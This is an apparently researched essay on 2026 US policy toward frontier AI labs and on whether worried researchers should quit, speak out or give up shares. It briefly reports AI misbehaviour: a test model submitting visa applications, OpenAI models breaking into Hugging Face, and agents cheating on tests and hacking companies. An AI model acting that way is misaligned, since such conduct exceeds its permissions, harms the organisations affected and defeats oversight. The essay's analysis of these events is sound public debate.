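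The task force's leaders, who had just dealt with an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications, warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but they attached no penalty to the warning. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the vice chairs, is to build a system for labs to give the government early notice of hacks, breaches and similar trouble. However, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), citing a Bloomberg report, notes that participants discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

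The accord set no deadlines, but the task force and the six companies agreed on some in early December, and the White House published them on X. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

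These are real deadlines, and anyone will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor by December 31. Oddly, though, a company can hire its auditor a month before it writes its own standards for the auditor to check. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

### Approving models without a licensing law

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer on 4 December, described a Senate bill that would require companies to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. It added that this would be "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". That description is surprising because the administration had just told AI firms to police themselves, but officials' actions since June explain it.

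Trump's June order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). But export controls then forced Anthropic's two newest models offline.

OpenAI was the next company to receive a request from the administration. On 26 June it announced that it would comply by offering its new GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". Hours later Anthropic said that the government would let it supply Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

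Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that by mid-July the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models, in a report carried by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. In August officials finalised a voluntary framework for testing models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The text was still secret two months later. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system and listed which models it covers as an open question.

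No statute requires a lab to get approval, so Transformer's remark would be wrong as a statement of law. It is right about practice, because a lab that receives a request from the White House knows what happened to Anthropic in June, which makes the request work much like an order. Because the framework is secret, outsiders don't know on what grounds officials may object or how a company could appeal.

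This informal control over releases is probably the strongest action the US government took on frontier AI in 2026. The insiders' warnings had little to do with it, since it was in place a month before the July letter. It also would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because it applies only to releases and OpenAI was still testing at least one of those models internally.

### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

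Federal investigators used their power to compel evidence in October. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to that month's CBS News report "FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents". The agency reportedly sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to the October Axios report "The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe". Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

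The inquiry gives the voluntary promises a little more weight. The commission can act against companies that deceive the public, so a company that falsely tells the public it has an independent safety auditor would risk a case. California's SB 53 could have a similar effect on any company that writes the accord's promises into its published safety framework.

On 12 November several nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices. They asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's November report, "OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development", the plaintiffs cited company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. The suit doesn't require the companies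 to change anything unless a judge rules for the plaintiffs.

The table separates the measures that companies must obey from those they have agreed to or may yet face.

| Measure | Binding on AI companies? | Penalty for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Order on terminology, 29 September | No, it instructs federal agencies | None |
| White House accord, 29 September | No | None |
| Task force's incident reporting, planned in October | Not yet | None named |
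| Auditor and control deadlines, 31 December and 31 January | No | None |
| Review of new models before release | Not formally | None in the June order, but officials have used export controls |
| FTC subpoenas, October | Yes, the recipients must respond | The agency can ask a court to enforce them |
| Lawsuit seeking a halt, November | Only if the court grants an order | Contempt of court, if the court grants one |

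### Did the warnings cause any of it?

Several of the changes came before 8 September, so Coxon cannot have caused them. The administration had already changed its mind about AI risk, which Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates to April, when Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. The FTC opened its inquiry over the summer. On 3 September, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three state laws cited reports of agents cheating on tests and hacking companies, and called them "a warning shot to us all". Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had announced their bill to ban superintelligence by 4 September.

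It is much harder to tell from the dates whether the warnings caused what came afterwards, because too much happened at once. OpenAI's leaders had issued their own warnings in the same fortnight as Coxon, and new incidents kept coming to light. Even the fact that Congress seemed to become more active is partly explained by its calendar. Irwin noted on 4 September that the Senate was in recess until the 14th, so a burst of activity later in the month was likely whatever anyone posted.

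The midterm elections were also approaching. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the Democrats looked increasingly likely to win both chambers and had put forward many AI proposals within a few weeks. A Republican president had an obvious reason to be seen doing something before the vote. The Democrats won control of Congress, which may also help to explain why the task force was setting deadlines in December, when the accord had none.

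Sharma resigned from the same company in February, before the public knew of any break-ins, and got no official response. This suggests that a resignation alone is not enough to prompt action, but the comparison is rough because Sharma's letter was also much vaguer and no senior colleague endorsed it. After the news from Hugging Face, at least six weeks passed without an accord before Coxon's post. Something in September may have made the difference. The insiders are a reasonable guess, but so are the election and the further incidents that kept accumulating.

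The accord's text is better evidence than its date of whether the insiders influenced it. Its clause about models that hack into systems matches the summer's incidents almost exactly, and officials would surely have wanted it even if Coxon had stayed in his job. The requirement to monitor alignment is more likely to reflect the insiders' warnings. The Congressional Research Service had read the June order as a move away from such concerns, but by late September the President had signed a document that included them. The insiders had spent two months talking mostly about alignment, so they probably deserve some of the credit, though a model breaking into another company's servers was also a strong reason to add the requirement.

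The signatories of the July letter did not get what they asked for. Neither the accord nor the December deadlines would help anyone slow the automation of AI research, and the six companies made their promises to an American president, with no other country involved. A draft House bill published in December would let regulators limit how fast capabilities grow, but Congress has not passed it.

The insider's warning most clearly linked to government action in 2026 came before July. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained to the Associated Press that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". O'Brien also traces officials' growing concern to Anthropic's warning about that model, and the June order followed within two months. Unlike Coxon, who warned the public about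 systems that nobody had built yet, Amodei told officials what one product could do to their computer networks.

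## If researchers think AI could kill everyone, why do they keep building it?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks all said publicly that AI might kill everyone. Coxon left Anthropic over it. Hubinger and Marks agreed with him and stayed. To many readers, only Coxon's behaviour made sense, and their reasoning goes like this:

1. Some AI researchers put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% or more.
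2. Anyone who sincerely believed that, and acted rightly, would stop helping to build it.
3. These researchers have not stopped.
4. So either they do not believe what they say, or they are acting wrongly.

The Current Affairs headline *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* sums up the whole argument. The logic is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the first three statements.

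At least some researchers seem to believe their own warnings. Coxon gave up unvested shares, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote about the danger for years before he joined an AI company. People who dismiss the warnings as marketing may be right about some other researchers, but marketing is a poor explanation for these two.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport takes the other view, that the researchers are acting wrongly. He doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent, but he objects that people who do expect a catastrophe are carrying on regardless. He thinks the real danger comes from a narrow kind of system, an agent with hacking tools and few safeguards that runs for days without supervision. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop work on such agents with "essentially zero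 impact on their projected revenue".

If Newport were right about the revenue, the commercial pressure that Marks cited would be no excuse. Newport is probably right that hacking tools and missing safeguards earn little. But coding agents are worth paying for largely because they can run for a long time unsupervised, and the labs depend on such agents themselves. Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its own agent, Claude Code, according to Willison. Newport also wrote that the Anthropic employees had declared "no interest in stopping", but the posts he quotes contain no such statement.

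The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* called the situation "not hypocrisy but a trap", because a company that stops loses the lead to whichever rival worries least. This is a better defence of companies than of individuals, because when one researcher resigns, the lab keeps its lead and looks for a replacement.

The argument doesn't apply to people who reject the 10% estimate. In an online discussion in 2025, one OpenAI employee said dangerous superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity, but thought the odds of it killing or disempowering people in the next few decades were tiny. The employee felt good about speeding up the technology, which is consistent with those views. It is harder to explain why people who accept the estimate stay in their jobs.

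### The reasons for staying

One such researcher, Carlsmith, left Open Philanthropy in November 2025, after studying AI risk at the foundation for almost seven years, to help Anthropic write the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave a "double-digit" probability that AI would destroy humanity's future. He added that Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important part in that destruction, and that "in a wiser, more prudent, and more coordinated world" no company would be allowed to build superintelligence with today's knowledge. One commenter wrote that the post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic".

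Carlsmith denies that someone who sincerely believes in the danger would have to quit. He argues that a frontier lab can do useful things that outsiders can't. It can study alignment in the most capable models and publish the results, show the public alarming behaviour by its models, and support regulation with the authority of a company that would have to obey it. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He concedes that this comparison can mislead, since Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing something else.

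The need for access to frontier models is the strongest of these reasons. Outsiders can test a model after its release, but at least one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. Before the break-in, only people with inside access could have studied it.

The hope of influencing a lab's decisions from the inside is shakier, as Carlsmith acknowledges. He is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at a significant cost to its business. Those are also the decisions where a conscientious employee's influence matters most, because a lab needs little persuasion to do the right thing when it costs little.

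Other people defend staying on the grounds that someone less worried would take the job. The post *Do you work at an AI lab? Please quit* told its readers, "You are a free person, and you can quit today." A commenter who put the odds of AI killing everyone above 50% disagreed, writing that a replacement "will be almost as good as you" at making models more capable but will "care far less than you do about AI existential risk". On this view, humanity is safer if worried people stay and wait until many of them can press their bosses for a pause.

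Some people extend this argument to staff who do no safety work. A commenter on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, a 2024 post by the AI safety organiser Remmelt Ellen, recommended ordinary engineering jobs to people who fear extinction, arguing that colleagues will find a worried engineer harder to dismiss than the safety team. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours also told Ellen that a lab job could be the best step for some of its readers, "even in non-safety roles". Extended this far, the argument justifies almost anyone taking almost any job at a lab, which is a reason to be suspicious of it.

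Finally, one person's exit changes little. In July 2026 Andrew Trask counted 5,567 people at Anthropic and 10,473 at OpenAI on LinkedIn, as Mowshowitz reported. But a researcher whose exit wouldn't matter probably can't steer the company either. To justify staying, the researcher has to be someone whose technical work others could easily do but whose influence on the company would be hard to replace. That is possible, especially for a senior safety researcher, but someone who liked the job would also want to believe it.

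Safety researchers can argue that their work only makes models safer, so they aren't helping to build dangerous AI and have no reason to stop. Whether they are right depends on what their research does for the rest of the company.

### What the critics answer

Any researcher can justify staying at an AI lab by saying "someone else would do it", and each may be right about their own job. But if a thousand researchers stay for that reason, together they supply the lab with its whole research staff. Carlsmith says the possibility that someone else will build superintelligence is the only viable justification for trying to build it, but he warns against the version of this argument that continues "and I want to be part of the action".

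He responds to the point about everyone reasoning alike by saying that the competitors could all stop if they were all reluctant, since each could act on the rule it wanted the others to follow. But some say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does, so restraint by Anthropic would not make them hold back. This argument is fair for rival companies but weaker for rival job applicants, who have made no such declaration and might well hesitate if they saw respected researchers refusing the work.

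Critics also doubt that people can work in a lab for years without adopting its outlook. Ellen argued that long hours among colleagues on the same payroll harm a person's judgement, and that managers can move safety researchers to other work: "You can abide, or get fired." Bagiński and Buteau, who wrote about the same dilemma in 2025, expect exposure to a lab to turn a person partly into "a worse version of oneself". They describe a gradual decline in which every compromise looks reasonable at the time, until someone who joined to change the company is content to be a little better than their likely replacement.

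Nobody has measured this drift, and the evidence for it is mostly testimony. Mrinank Sharma wrote on leaving Anthropic that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Carlsmith takes the danger seriously because he thinks people are "quite epistemically permeable", meaning they absorb the beliefs around them. He published his views before joining Anthropic, which agreed that he could write without its approval on anything except his own work there. He also said that losing the ability to write publicly would be a strong reason to leave. These are good precautions because outsiders can check them, but few employees have years of published opinions to compare with their later ones.

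Ellen argued that safety research does harm because methods for inspecting and steering models also make them easier to sell, and findings about dangerous capabilities give other researchers ideas. He added that looking serious about safety helps labs "recruit idealistic capability researchers, lobby politicians, and market to consumers".

How convincing this is depends on the research. A method that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably clearly helps sales, while a test of whether a model hides its objectives helps much less and may even delay a release. As for respectability, a commenter replied to Ellen that if worried researchers left, "The safety-washing will still be done, just marginally less effectively." That is probably true of one departure, but it would be less true if the people leaving were well known and explained why.

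### What one resignation is worth

Let d be the amount by which a researcher's quitting lowers the chance of human extinction, so d is negative if quitting raises it. With about 8 billion people alive, quitting saves an expected d × 8 billion lives. This figure is an average over all possible outcomes, most of which the resignation does not affect.

Suppose a researcher thinks the chance of extinction is 10%, and quitting would lower it by one in a million, to 9.9999%. Then d is 0.000001, and quitting saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If the researcher had started from 30%, quitting would have lowered the chance to 29.9999% and saved the same 8,000. The starting figure cancels out:

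(chance if they stay − chance if they quit) × 8 billion = d × 8 billion

The 10% that dominated the headlines therefore has very little effect on the decision. It matters somewhat, because d would be zero if AI posed no danger, and someone who thinks the danger is larger may reasonably guess a larger d. But doubling the danger at most roughly doubles d, and a researcher can't infer from the size of the danger whether d is positive or negative.

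To see whether a worried researcher's work raises or lowers the risk, suppose a lab employs 1,000 researchers and adds one percentage point to the chance of extinction, after allowing for what rivals would do without it. Divided equally, that is 0.001 of a percentage point, or one in 100,000, per researcher. Suppose also that each worried researcher, by arguing for caution and catching problems, lowers the chance by one in a million compared with a replacement who doesn't care. These numbers are invented, but a real estimate would need the same quantities.

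If the replacement is 95% as good at the technical work, quitting removes only 5% of the researcher's contribution to the danger, which saves 4,000 expected lives. But it also removes the researcher's good influence, which would have saved 8,000. Quitting therefore results in a net 4,000 more expected deaths, so the researcher should stay.

If the replacement is only 80% as good, quitting saves 16,000 expected lives by slowing the work and still loses 8,000 through reduced influence, so the researcher should quit. Quitting breaks even if the replacement is 90% as good. No lab can predict the quality of its next hire that precisely, let alone quantify how much one cautious colleague reduces the risk of extinction.

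Researchers even disagree about whether Anthropic does more good than harm. Carlsmith thinks it does in expectation, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. If he is right, helping Anthropic keep up with its rivals makes the world safer, and quitting is a mistake. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, evidently came to the opposite view. The two could agree on the chance of extinction and still disagree about whether to work at Anthropic.

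Some people will reject the whole calculation. A getaway driver is not excused because another driver was available, and these critics think nobody should help impose a grave risk on people who never agreed to it, whatever a replacement would do. Their objection depends heavily on the 10% and hardly at all on d. Carlsmith accepts that this is a separate question from whether staying does good, and answers it mainly with an intuition that some safety researchers he knows at AI companies are acting rightly. That intuition is easier to share about someone who tests models for deception than about someone who makes them more capable. Most of the replies don't rebut the charge that people who make models more capable are acting wrongly.

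### If 5% or 30% leave together

One researcher's resignation has little effect because the lab hires the next person on its list. Replacing many researchers at once is much harder, since a lab that loses 300 runs out of people who have trained a frontier model before.

The table continues the example of a lab with 1,000 researchers. It assumes that the more people leave, the worse their replacements are.

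| Who quits | Replacements' skill | Expected lives saved by slower work | Expected lives lost with their influence | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 researcher | 95% | 4,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 lost |
| 50 researchers (5%) | 85% | 600,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 saved |
| 300 researchers (30%) | 50% | 12 million | 2.4 million | 9.6 million saved |
| 300 researchers, including nearly all the cautious ones | 50% | 12 million | 24 million | 12 million lost |

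Quitting can do harm when one researcher does it alone but good when many do it together. A researcher could therefore be right to stay today and right to leave with a group tomorrow, without changing any belief about AI. One Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable said something close to this in 2025. The employee thought the work was probably good on balance, but would probably quit if large numbers of people at other labs felt and reasoned the same way about it.

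The people most likely to walk out are the ones who worry most, and if a lab lost nearly all of them, each departure might do far more damage than a single one does now. The last row sets that damage at ten times as much, which is enough to reverse the result. A walkout by safety staff alone would be the worst version, since it would barely slow the work. A walkout at one careful lab could also just move the lead to another lab.

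A group of researchers can also act without leaving. *Do you work at an AI lab?* also suggested forming a union, and going on strike to demand that labs drop capability research in favour of alignment. The commenter who had defended staying replied that "Right now going on strike would just get you fired", but that it might accomplish something in a year or two. The commenter liked the idea of a union but worried that it might put salaries ahead of preventing extinction. A strike does have a clear advantage over mass resignation, because the cautious people return to the labs afterwards.

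Employees have made a frontier lab reverse a decision before. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board fired Sam Altman, and he was back within days. But Microsoft had offered them jobs, and they wanted the company to carry on as before. It is much harder to ask people to refuse to build something when their pay depends on building it.

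Employees of rival companies can also organise together, as hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI did in 2026 when they signed an open letter against pressure from the US Department of War to loosen limits on military AI. The signatories accused officials of dividing the companies by making each one afraid that its rival would yield. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand", they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Similarly, a researcher who fears extinction and would stop building AI if others did has to find out whether they would.

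The July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", gives a rough idea of how many people might join a walkout. By Trask's count, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening it appeared, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Signing carried little risk, since Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter and it did not call for anyone to stop work. To reach 30%, a walkout would need about three times as many people as signed at Anthropic and nine times as many at OpenAI, and those who joined could lose their jobs. These percentages cover all staff, though, and Mowshowitz thought the share was a lot higher among the biggest names. He also noted that xAI was conspicuously missing, which is a problem for any plan in which every lab's researchers stop together.

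Collective refusal may also become less effective as labs automate their work. If models already write most of a lab's code, a strike by the people who used to write it would disrupt less work than it once would have. A lab that fully automated its research could lose 30% of its researchers and hardly slow down. Until research is fully automated, though, the remaining researchers may be harder to replace than ever, because each directs more of the work.

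### Staying, but saying the race should stop

Bagiński and Buteau accept that a worried person might do some good inside a lab, and they do not ask everyone to quit. But they think anyone there who would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) to the present race should say so publicly, in words that outsiders understand. Employees with influence should also press their lab to let staff speak without retaliation, and say publicly if it refuses. They want others who worry about AI to praise people who join a lab and speak out, and to be "deeply skeptical of the motives" of those who join and keep quiet.

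This makes the consistency argument more modest. A sincere believer no longer has to stop, but does have to say that everyone should. Most of the reasons for staying don't apply to this version. It doesn't matter that someone less careful would take the job, because nobody has to give up a job, and the speaker isn't promising to stop alone. Bagiński and Buteau compare this to the nuclear arms race, in which the United States kept building warheads while people openly supported agreed cuts.

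Several lab employees answered in the comments, and some of them supported a ban or a long moratorium outright. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, did not. He thought a ban was politically infeasible and would probably work badly if governments tried one. He argued that publicly calling for one would either go unnoticed or annoy the colleagues he was trying to influence, and that senior managers might come to see safety researchers as troublemakers. He expected an internal memo to change more minds with fewer drawbacks. He also doubted that a few more people speaking out would sway politicians who had already heard from Geoffrey Hinton.

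Another commenter signed the 2023 pause letter but came to think it was premature. Calling for a pause too early might use up political support that would be more useful later, when there is better evidence of misalignment and AI systems can do some of the alignment research themselves.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants a global halt, replied to Nanda that politicians look to people inside the labs to judge whether the danger is real, and take their silence as reassurance. He cared less about whether a ban was achievable, because people who say a ban would be better show the world what they believe. He also thought that a lab that stopped researchers from giving interviews for saying this was probably not one they could hope to improve from inside.

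Soares has the stronger argument. Nanda's doubts about a ban are a good reason for Nanda not to call for one, since Bagiński and Buteau only ask people to say what they believe. But those doubts don't justify silence from someone who privately thinks the race should stop. The objection that people could lose influence by speaking out is a real one, but the risk depends on the lab, and it looks smaller at Anthropic now that Hubinger has spoken so bluntly while working there. Still, almost a quarter of the people on akrolsmir's copy of the July list withheld their names.

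Nanda signed that letter, writing that coordinating a change of pace might be necessary and would take preparation, so creating the option was "obviously good". Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had already backed coordination in the 2025 discussion, went further: "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Soares called the letter "softpedaling". He wrote that if experts disagreed this badly about the safety of a bridge, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. Mowshowitz thought the letter had to be vague to get so many senior people to sign.

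Public statements of this kind reveal less now that they are easier to make. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic itself argued for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow the development of new frontier models. An Anthropic employee who says the whole industry should slow down together is now repeating the company's position. It would take more nerve to say that Anthropic should slow down even if its rivals do not.

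## Does it help if a researcher gives up shares in an AI company?

A researcher at a frontier lab who publicly calls for the race to stop still gets richer if it continues. The obvious remedy is divestment, which means selling, refusing or giving up a financial stake because of what the company does. People argue that divestment frees the researcher's judgement from a financial interest, makes the warning more believable, and hurts the company. Giving up shares can make a warning much more believable, but it does less to correct judgement that the shares have already shaped, and it has almost no effect on the company.

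### How shares reward silence

Suppose a lab grants a new researcher $4 million in shares, which vest in equal parts every three months for four years. Each instalment is worth $250,000, or $750,000 if the share price triples. If the researcher becomes alarmed in the second year, the next instalment is always less than three months away, so it is easy to keep putting off the decision to leave.

A stock market listing adds a further wait before employees can give up their shares. After Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, most holders faced a lockup of up to 180 days, during which they could not sell. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Until then, an employee who says something that frightens investors also lowers the value of shares their colleagues are waiting to sell.

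Vested shares should leave people freer to talk, since they have already earned them, but OpenAI's departing staff could still lose theirs. In May 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) revealed that the company asked them to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, which for some people was worth millions of dollars. In two cases from Piper's follow-up story, excerpted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the company gave people seven days to decide.

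Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement and expected to lose his vested equity as a result. The New York Times reported in June that the equity was worth about $1.7 million, and he has written that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

The day after Piper's first story, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He said he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo reported that documents leaked to Vox a few days later suggested otherwise, because he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms. Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI* that the only remedy at first was to contact Altman privately. The company soon told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from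 their promise not to criticise it, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

The fact that OpenAI never took anyone's shares is not very reassuring, because the threat alone could have kept former employees quiet, and outsiders cannot count the criticisms they decided not to make. A private company can also apply pressure less openly by excluding critics from share sales, since its staff can usually sell only in sales that it arranges. Neither kind of pressure works on someone who owns no shares, which is the best argument for divestment as a protection for free speech.

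### Whether a stake changes what people believe

A researcher who chooses to keep quiet for money usually knows they are doing it. Shares may also change what a researcher honestly believes, which is harder to notice.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) tested this kind of bias in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*. They gave pairs of students the evidence from a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist claimed $100,000 from a car driver. One student bargained for the motorcyclist and the other for the driver, and their pay depended on the settlement. Before bargaining, each student privately guessed what the judge had awarded, and earned a bonus if the guess was close.

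Among students who knew their side before reading the evidence, those on the motorcyclist's side guessed about $18,600 higher on average than their opponents. The gap was about $6,900 among students who learned their side only after reading. In the first group, 28% of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% in the second.

The students on both sides had read the same pages and earned more for an accurate guess, so they were mostly fooling themselves rather than each other. Only a few dollars were at stake, since each $10,000 in the lawsuit was worth $1 to them. The experiment doesn't show that bias grows in proportion to the money, but it does make it hard to believe that a researcher with $2 million in shares isn't biased at all.

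The students in this experiment were biased largely because they already had a stake when they read the evidence. A researcher who gives up shares after three years at a lab has spent those years interpreting test results as a shareholder, and giving up the shares doesn't undo those interpretations. If the finding applies to AI researchers, refusing equity when joining a lab protects judgement better than giving it up when leaving. However, the students never gave up their stakes, so the experiment can't show how quickly the bias fades once a stake is gone.

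A researcher could also keep the shares and disclose them, but disclosure can make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen the jar up close. Advisers who earned more for accurate guesses suggested $16.48 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was too high suggested $20.16 if they kept this secret and $24.16 if they disclosed it, perhaps because they felt it was more acceptable to exaggerate once the listener had been warned. Guessers discounted the advice after a disclosure, but not by enough, so their guesses were still higher than those of people who knew nothing about the conflict.

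Evidence from outside the laboratory points the same way but is harder to interpret. In 1998 Henry Stelfox and colleagues studied doctors who had written about calcium-channel blockers, a group of heart drugs whose safety was then in dispute. Of the doctors who supported the drugs, 96% had financial ties to companies that made them, compared with 60% of neutral doctors and 37% of critics. The money may have changed the doctors' opinions, or the companies may have hired doctors who already liked their products. The same uncertainty applies to AI labs, because people who think AI will go well are more likely to apply for a job there.

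It is also unclear whether owning AI shares encourages or discourages researchers from warning about extinction. If such warnings frighten investors, they go against a shareholder's financial interest, and selling the shares would make it easier to speak. If they advertise how powerful the product is, as critics of the industry believe, a shareholder who gives them may be raising the value of their own shares. Jacob Coxon was responding to that suspicion when he told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still held equity in OpenAI.

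Giving up shares doesn't remove other sources of bias. A researcher who refuses equity but stays at the company still has a salary and friends who work on the same models. One who leaves and becomes famous for warning of catastrophe would be embarrassed to decide later that the danger was smaller than they had thought.

### When a sacrifice makes a warning believable

A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere person would not find it worth the price. Giving up shares is one only under certain conditions. Let E be the value of the shares. Let S be what being believed is worth to a sincere warner, and I what it is worth to an insincere one. The sacrifice tells them apart when

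I < E < S

Suppose the shares are worth $2 million. A sincere researcher would give up as much as $5 million to have a warning believed, because she thinks that might make a catastrophe less likely. An insincere one wants attention, and would give up at most $500,000 for it. Only the sincere researcher gives up the shares, so observers can take the sacrifice as proof of sincerity. Observers could not tell the two apart if the shares were worth $300,000, because both would give them up, or $20 million, because both would keep them.

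Observers should look at the net loss, which is often smaller than the headlines suggest. If the insincere researcher expects resigning to bring a book contract and a better job worth $1.7 million, giving up $2 million in shares costs only $300,000. That is less than the $500,000 the attention is worth, so the insincere researcher resigns too. Counting unvested shares also overstates the loss, because most of them are payment for future work. Someone who gives up three more years of vesting no longer has to do those three years of work, and can sell that time to another employer.

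By this standard, Kokotajlo sent a very clear signal. He had already earned the shares he put at risk, and they were most of what his family owned. When he refused to sign the agreement, such agreements were not yet in the news, so he had little reason to expect fame. He kept the shares in the end, but the signal depends on what he expected to lose. Coxon's decision to give up unvested shares is harder to judge, because he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and his resignation made him famous within a day.

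In practice, some sincere researchers keep their shares and some insincere ones give them up, so the split is less neat than the inequality requires. Suppose 1,000 researchers warn of extinction, half of them sincere, and 20% of the sincere ones and 2% of the others would give up their shares. Then 100 sincere and 10 insincere researchers do so, and an observer can be 91% sure that any one of them is sincere. Of the 890 who keep their shares, 400 are sincere, or 45%, which is close to the 50% the observer started with. With these made-up but reasonable numbers, giving up shares is strong evidence of sincerity, but keeping them is very weak evidence of insincerity. Owning shares is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a researcher's warning as marketing.

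Giving up shares can suggest that a researcher is sincere, but sincere people are often wrong. Officials also need evidence that the warning is right, and giving up shares doesn't provide it, however much they are worth. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) thought the lost shares protected Coxon from the charge of hypocrisy, but complained that he offered no documents or examples that a regulator could act on.

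### Why the company barely notices

When a researcher sells 1,000 shares, the buyer pays the researcher, and the company has the same cash, chips and number of shares outstanding as before. If the researcher instead gives up unvested shares, the company keeps them and can offer them to a replacement, so the sacrifice slightly benefits the other shareholders.

Selling could still hurt a company indirectly by raising its cost of capital, which is the return investors demand for putting money into it. If enough people refuse to own a company's shares, the price has to fall until others are willing to hold more of them. The company must then sell a larger stake for each dollar it raises, and some projects stop being worthwhile.

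Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, worked out how large this effect is. Slides that Berk and van Binsbergen (2023) presented under the same title give the approximation:

extra cost of capital ≈ M × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

M is the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rather than safe assets, historically about 6% a year. V is the shunned companies' share of the whole market, and γ is the fraction of investors' wealth that belongs to people who refuse to hold those companies. The correlation ρ measures how closely the shunned shares move with all the others. When ρ is near 1, the shunned shares are almost interchangeable with the rest, so the remaining investors will buy more of them for a very small discount.

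For ethical investing in the United States, Berk and van Binsbergen set V at 27%, γ at 2% and ρ at 0.93. With these values, divestment raises the return a company must earn on a new project by 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), for example from 10% to 10.0044%. The increase is only 10.6 basis points even with the impact investing industry's own estimate of its size, around 33% of the market. They calculated that divesting investors would need to own more than 80% of the market to change what companies do.

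They also tested the prediction against share prices. When a company joined the FTSE4Good US index, which an ethical fund follows, its price rose by about a quarter of one percent, too little to distinguish from chance.

Divestment should have more effect on AI shares than in that case, because they move less closely with the rest of the market and their prices swing more. The approximation assumes that the shunned shares are about as volatile as the market, but in the full formula the effect grows with the square of their relative volatility. Suppose AI companies make up 30% of the market, and their shares have a correlation of 0.8 with the rest of it and swing one and a half times as much. If investors with 2% of all wealth refused to hold these shares, the companies' cost of capital would rise by about 3 basis points, or $3 million a year on a $10 billion data centre.

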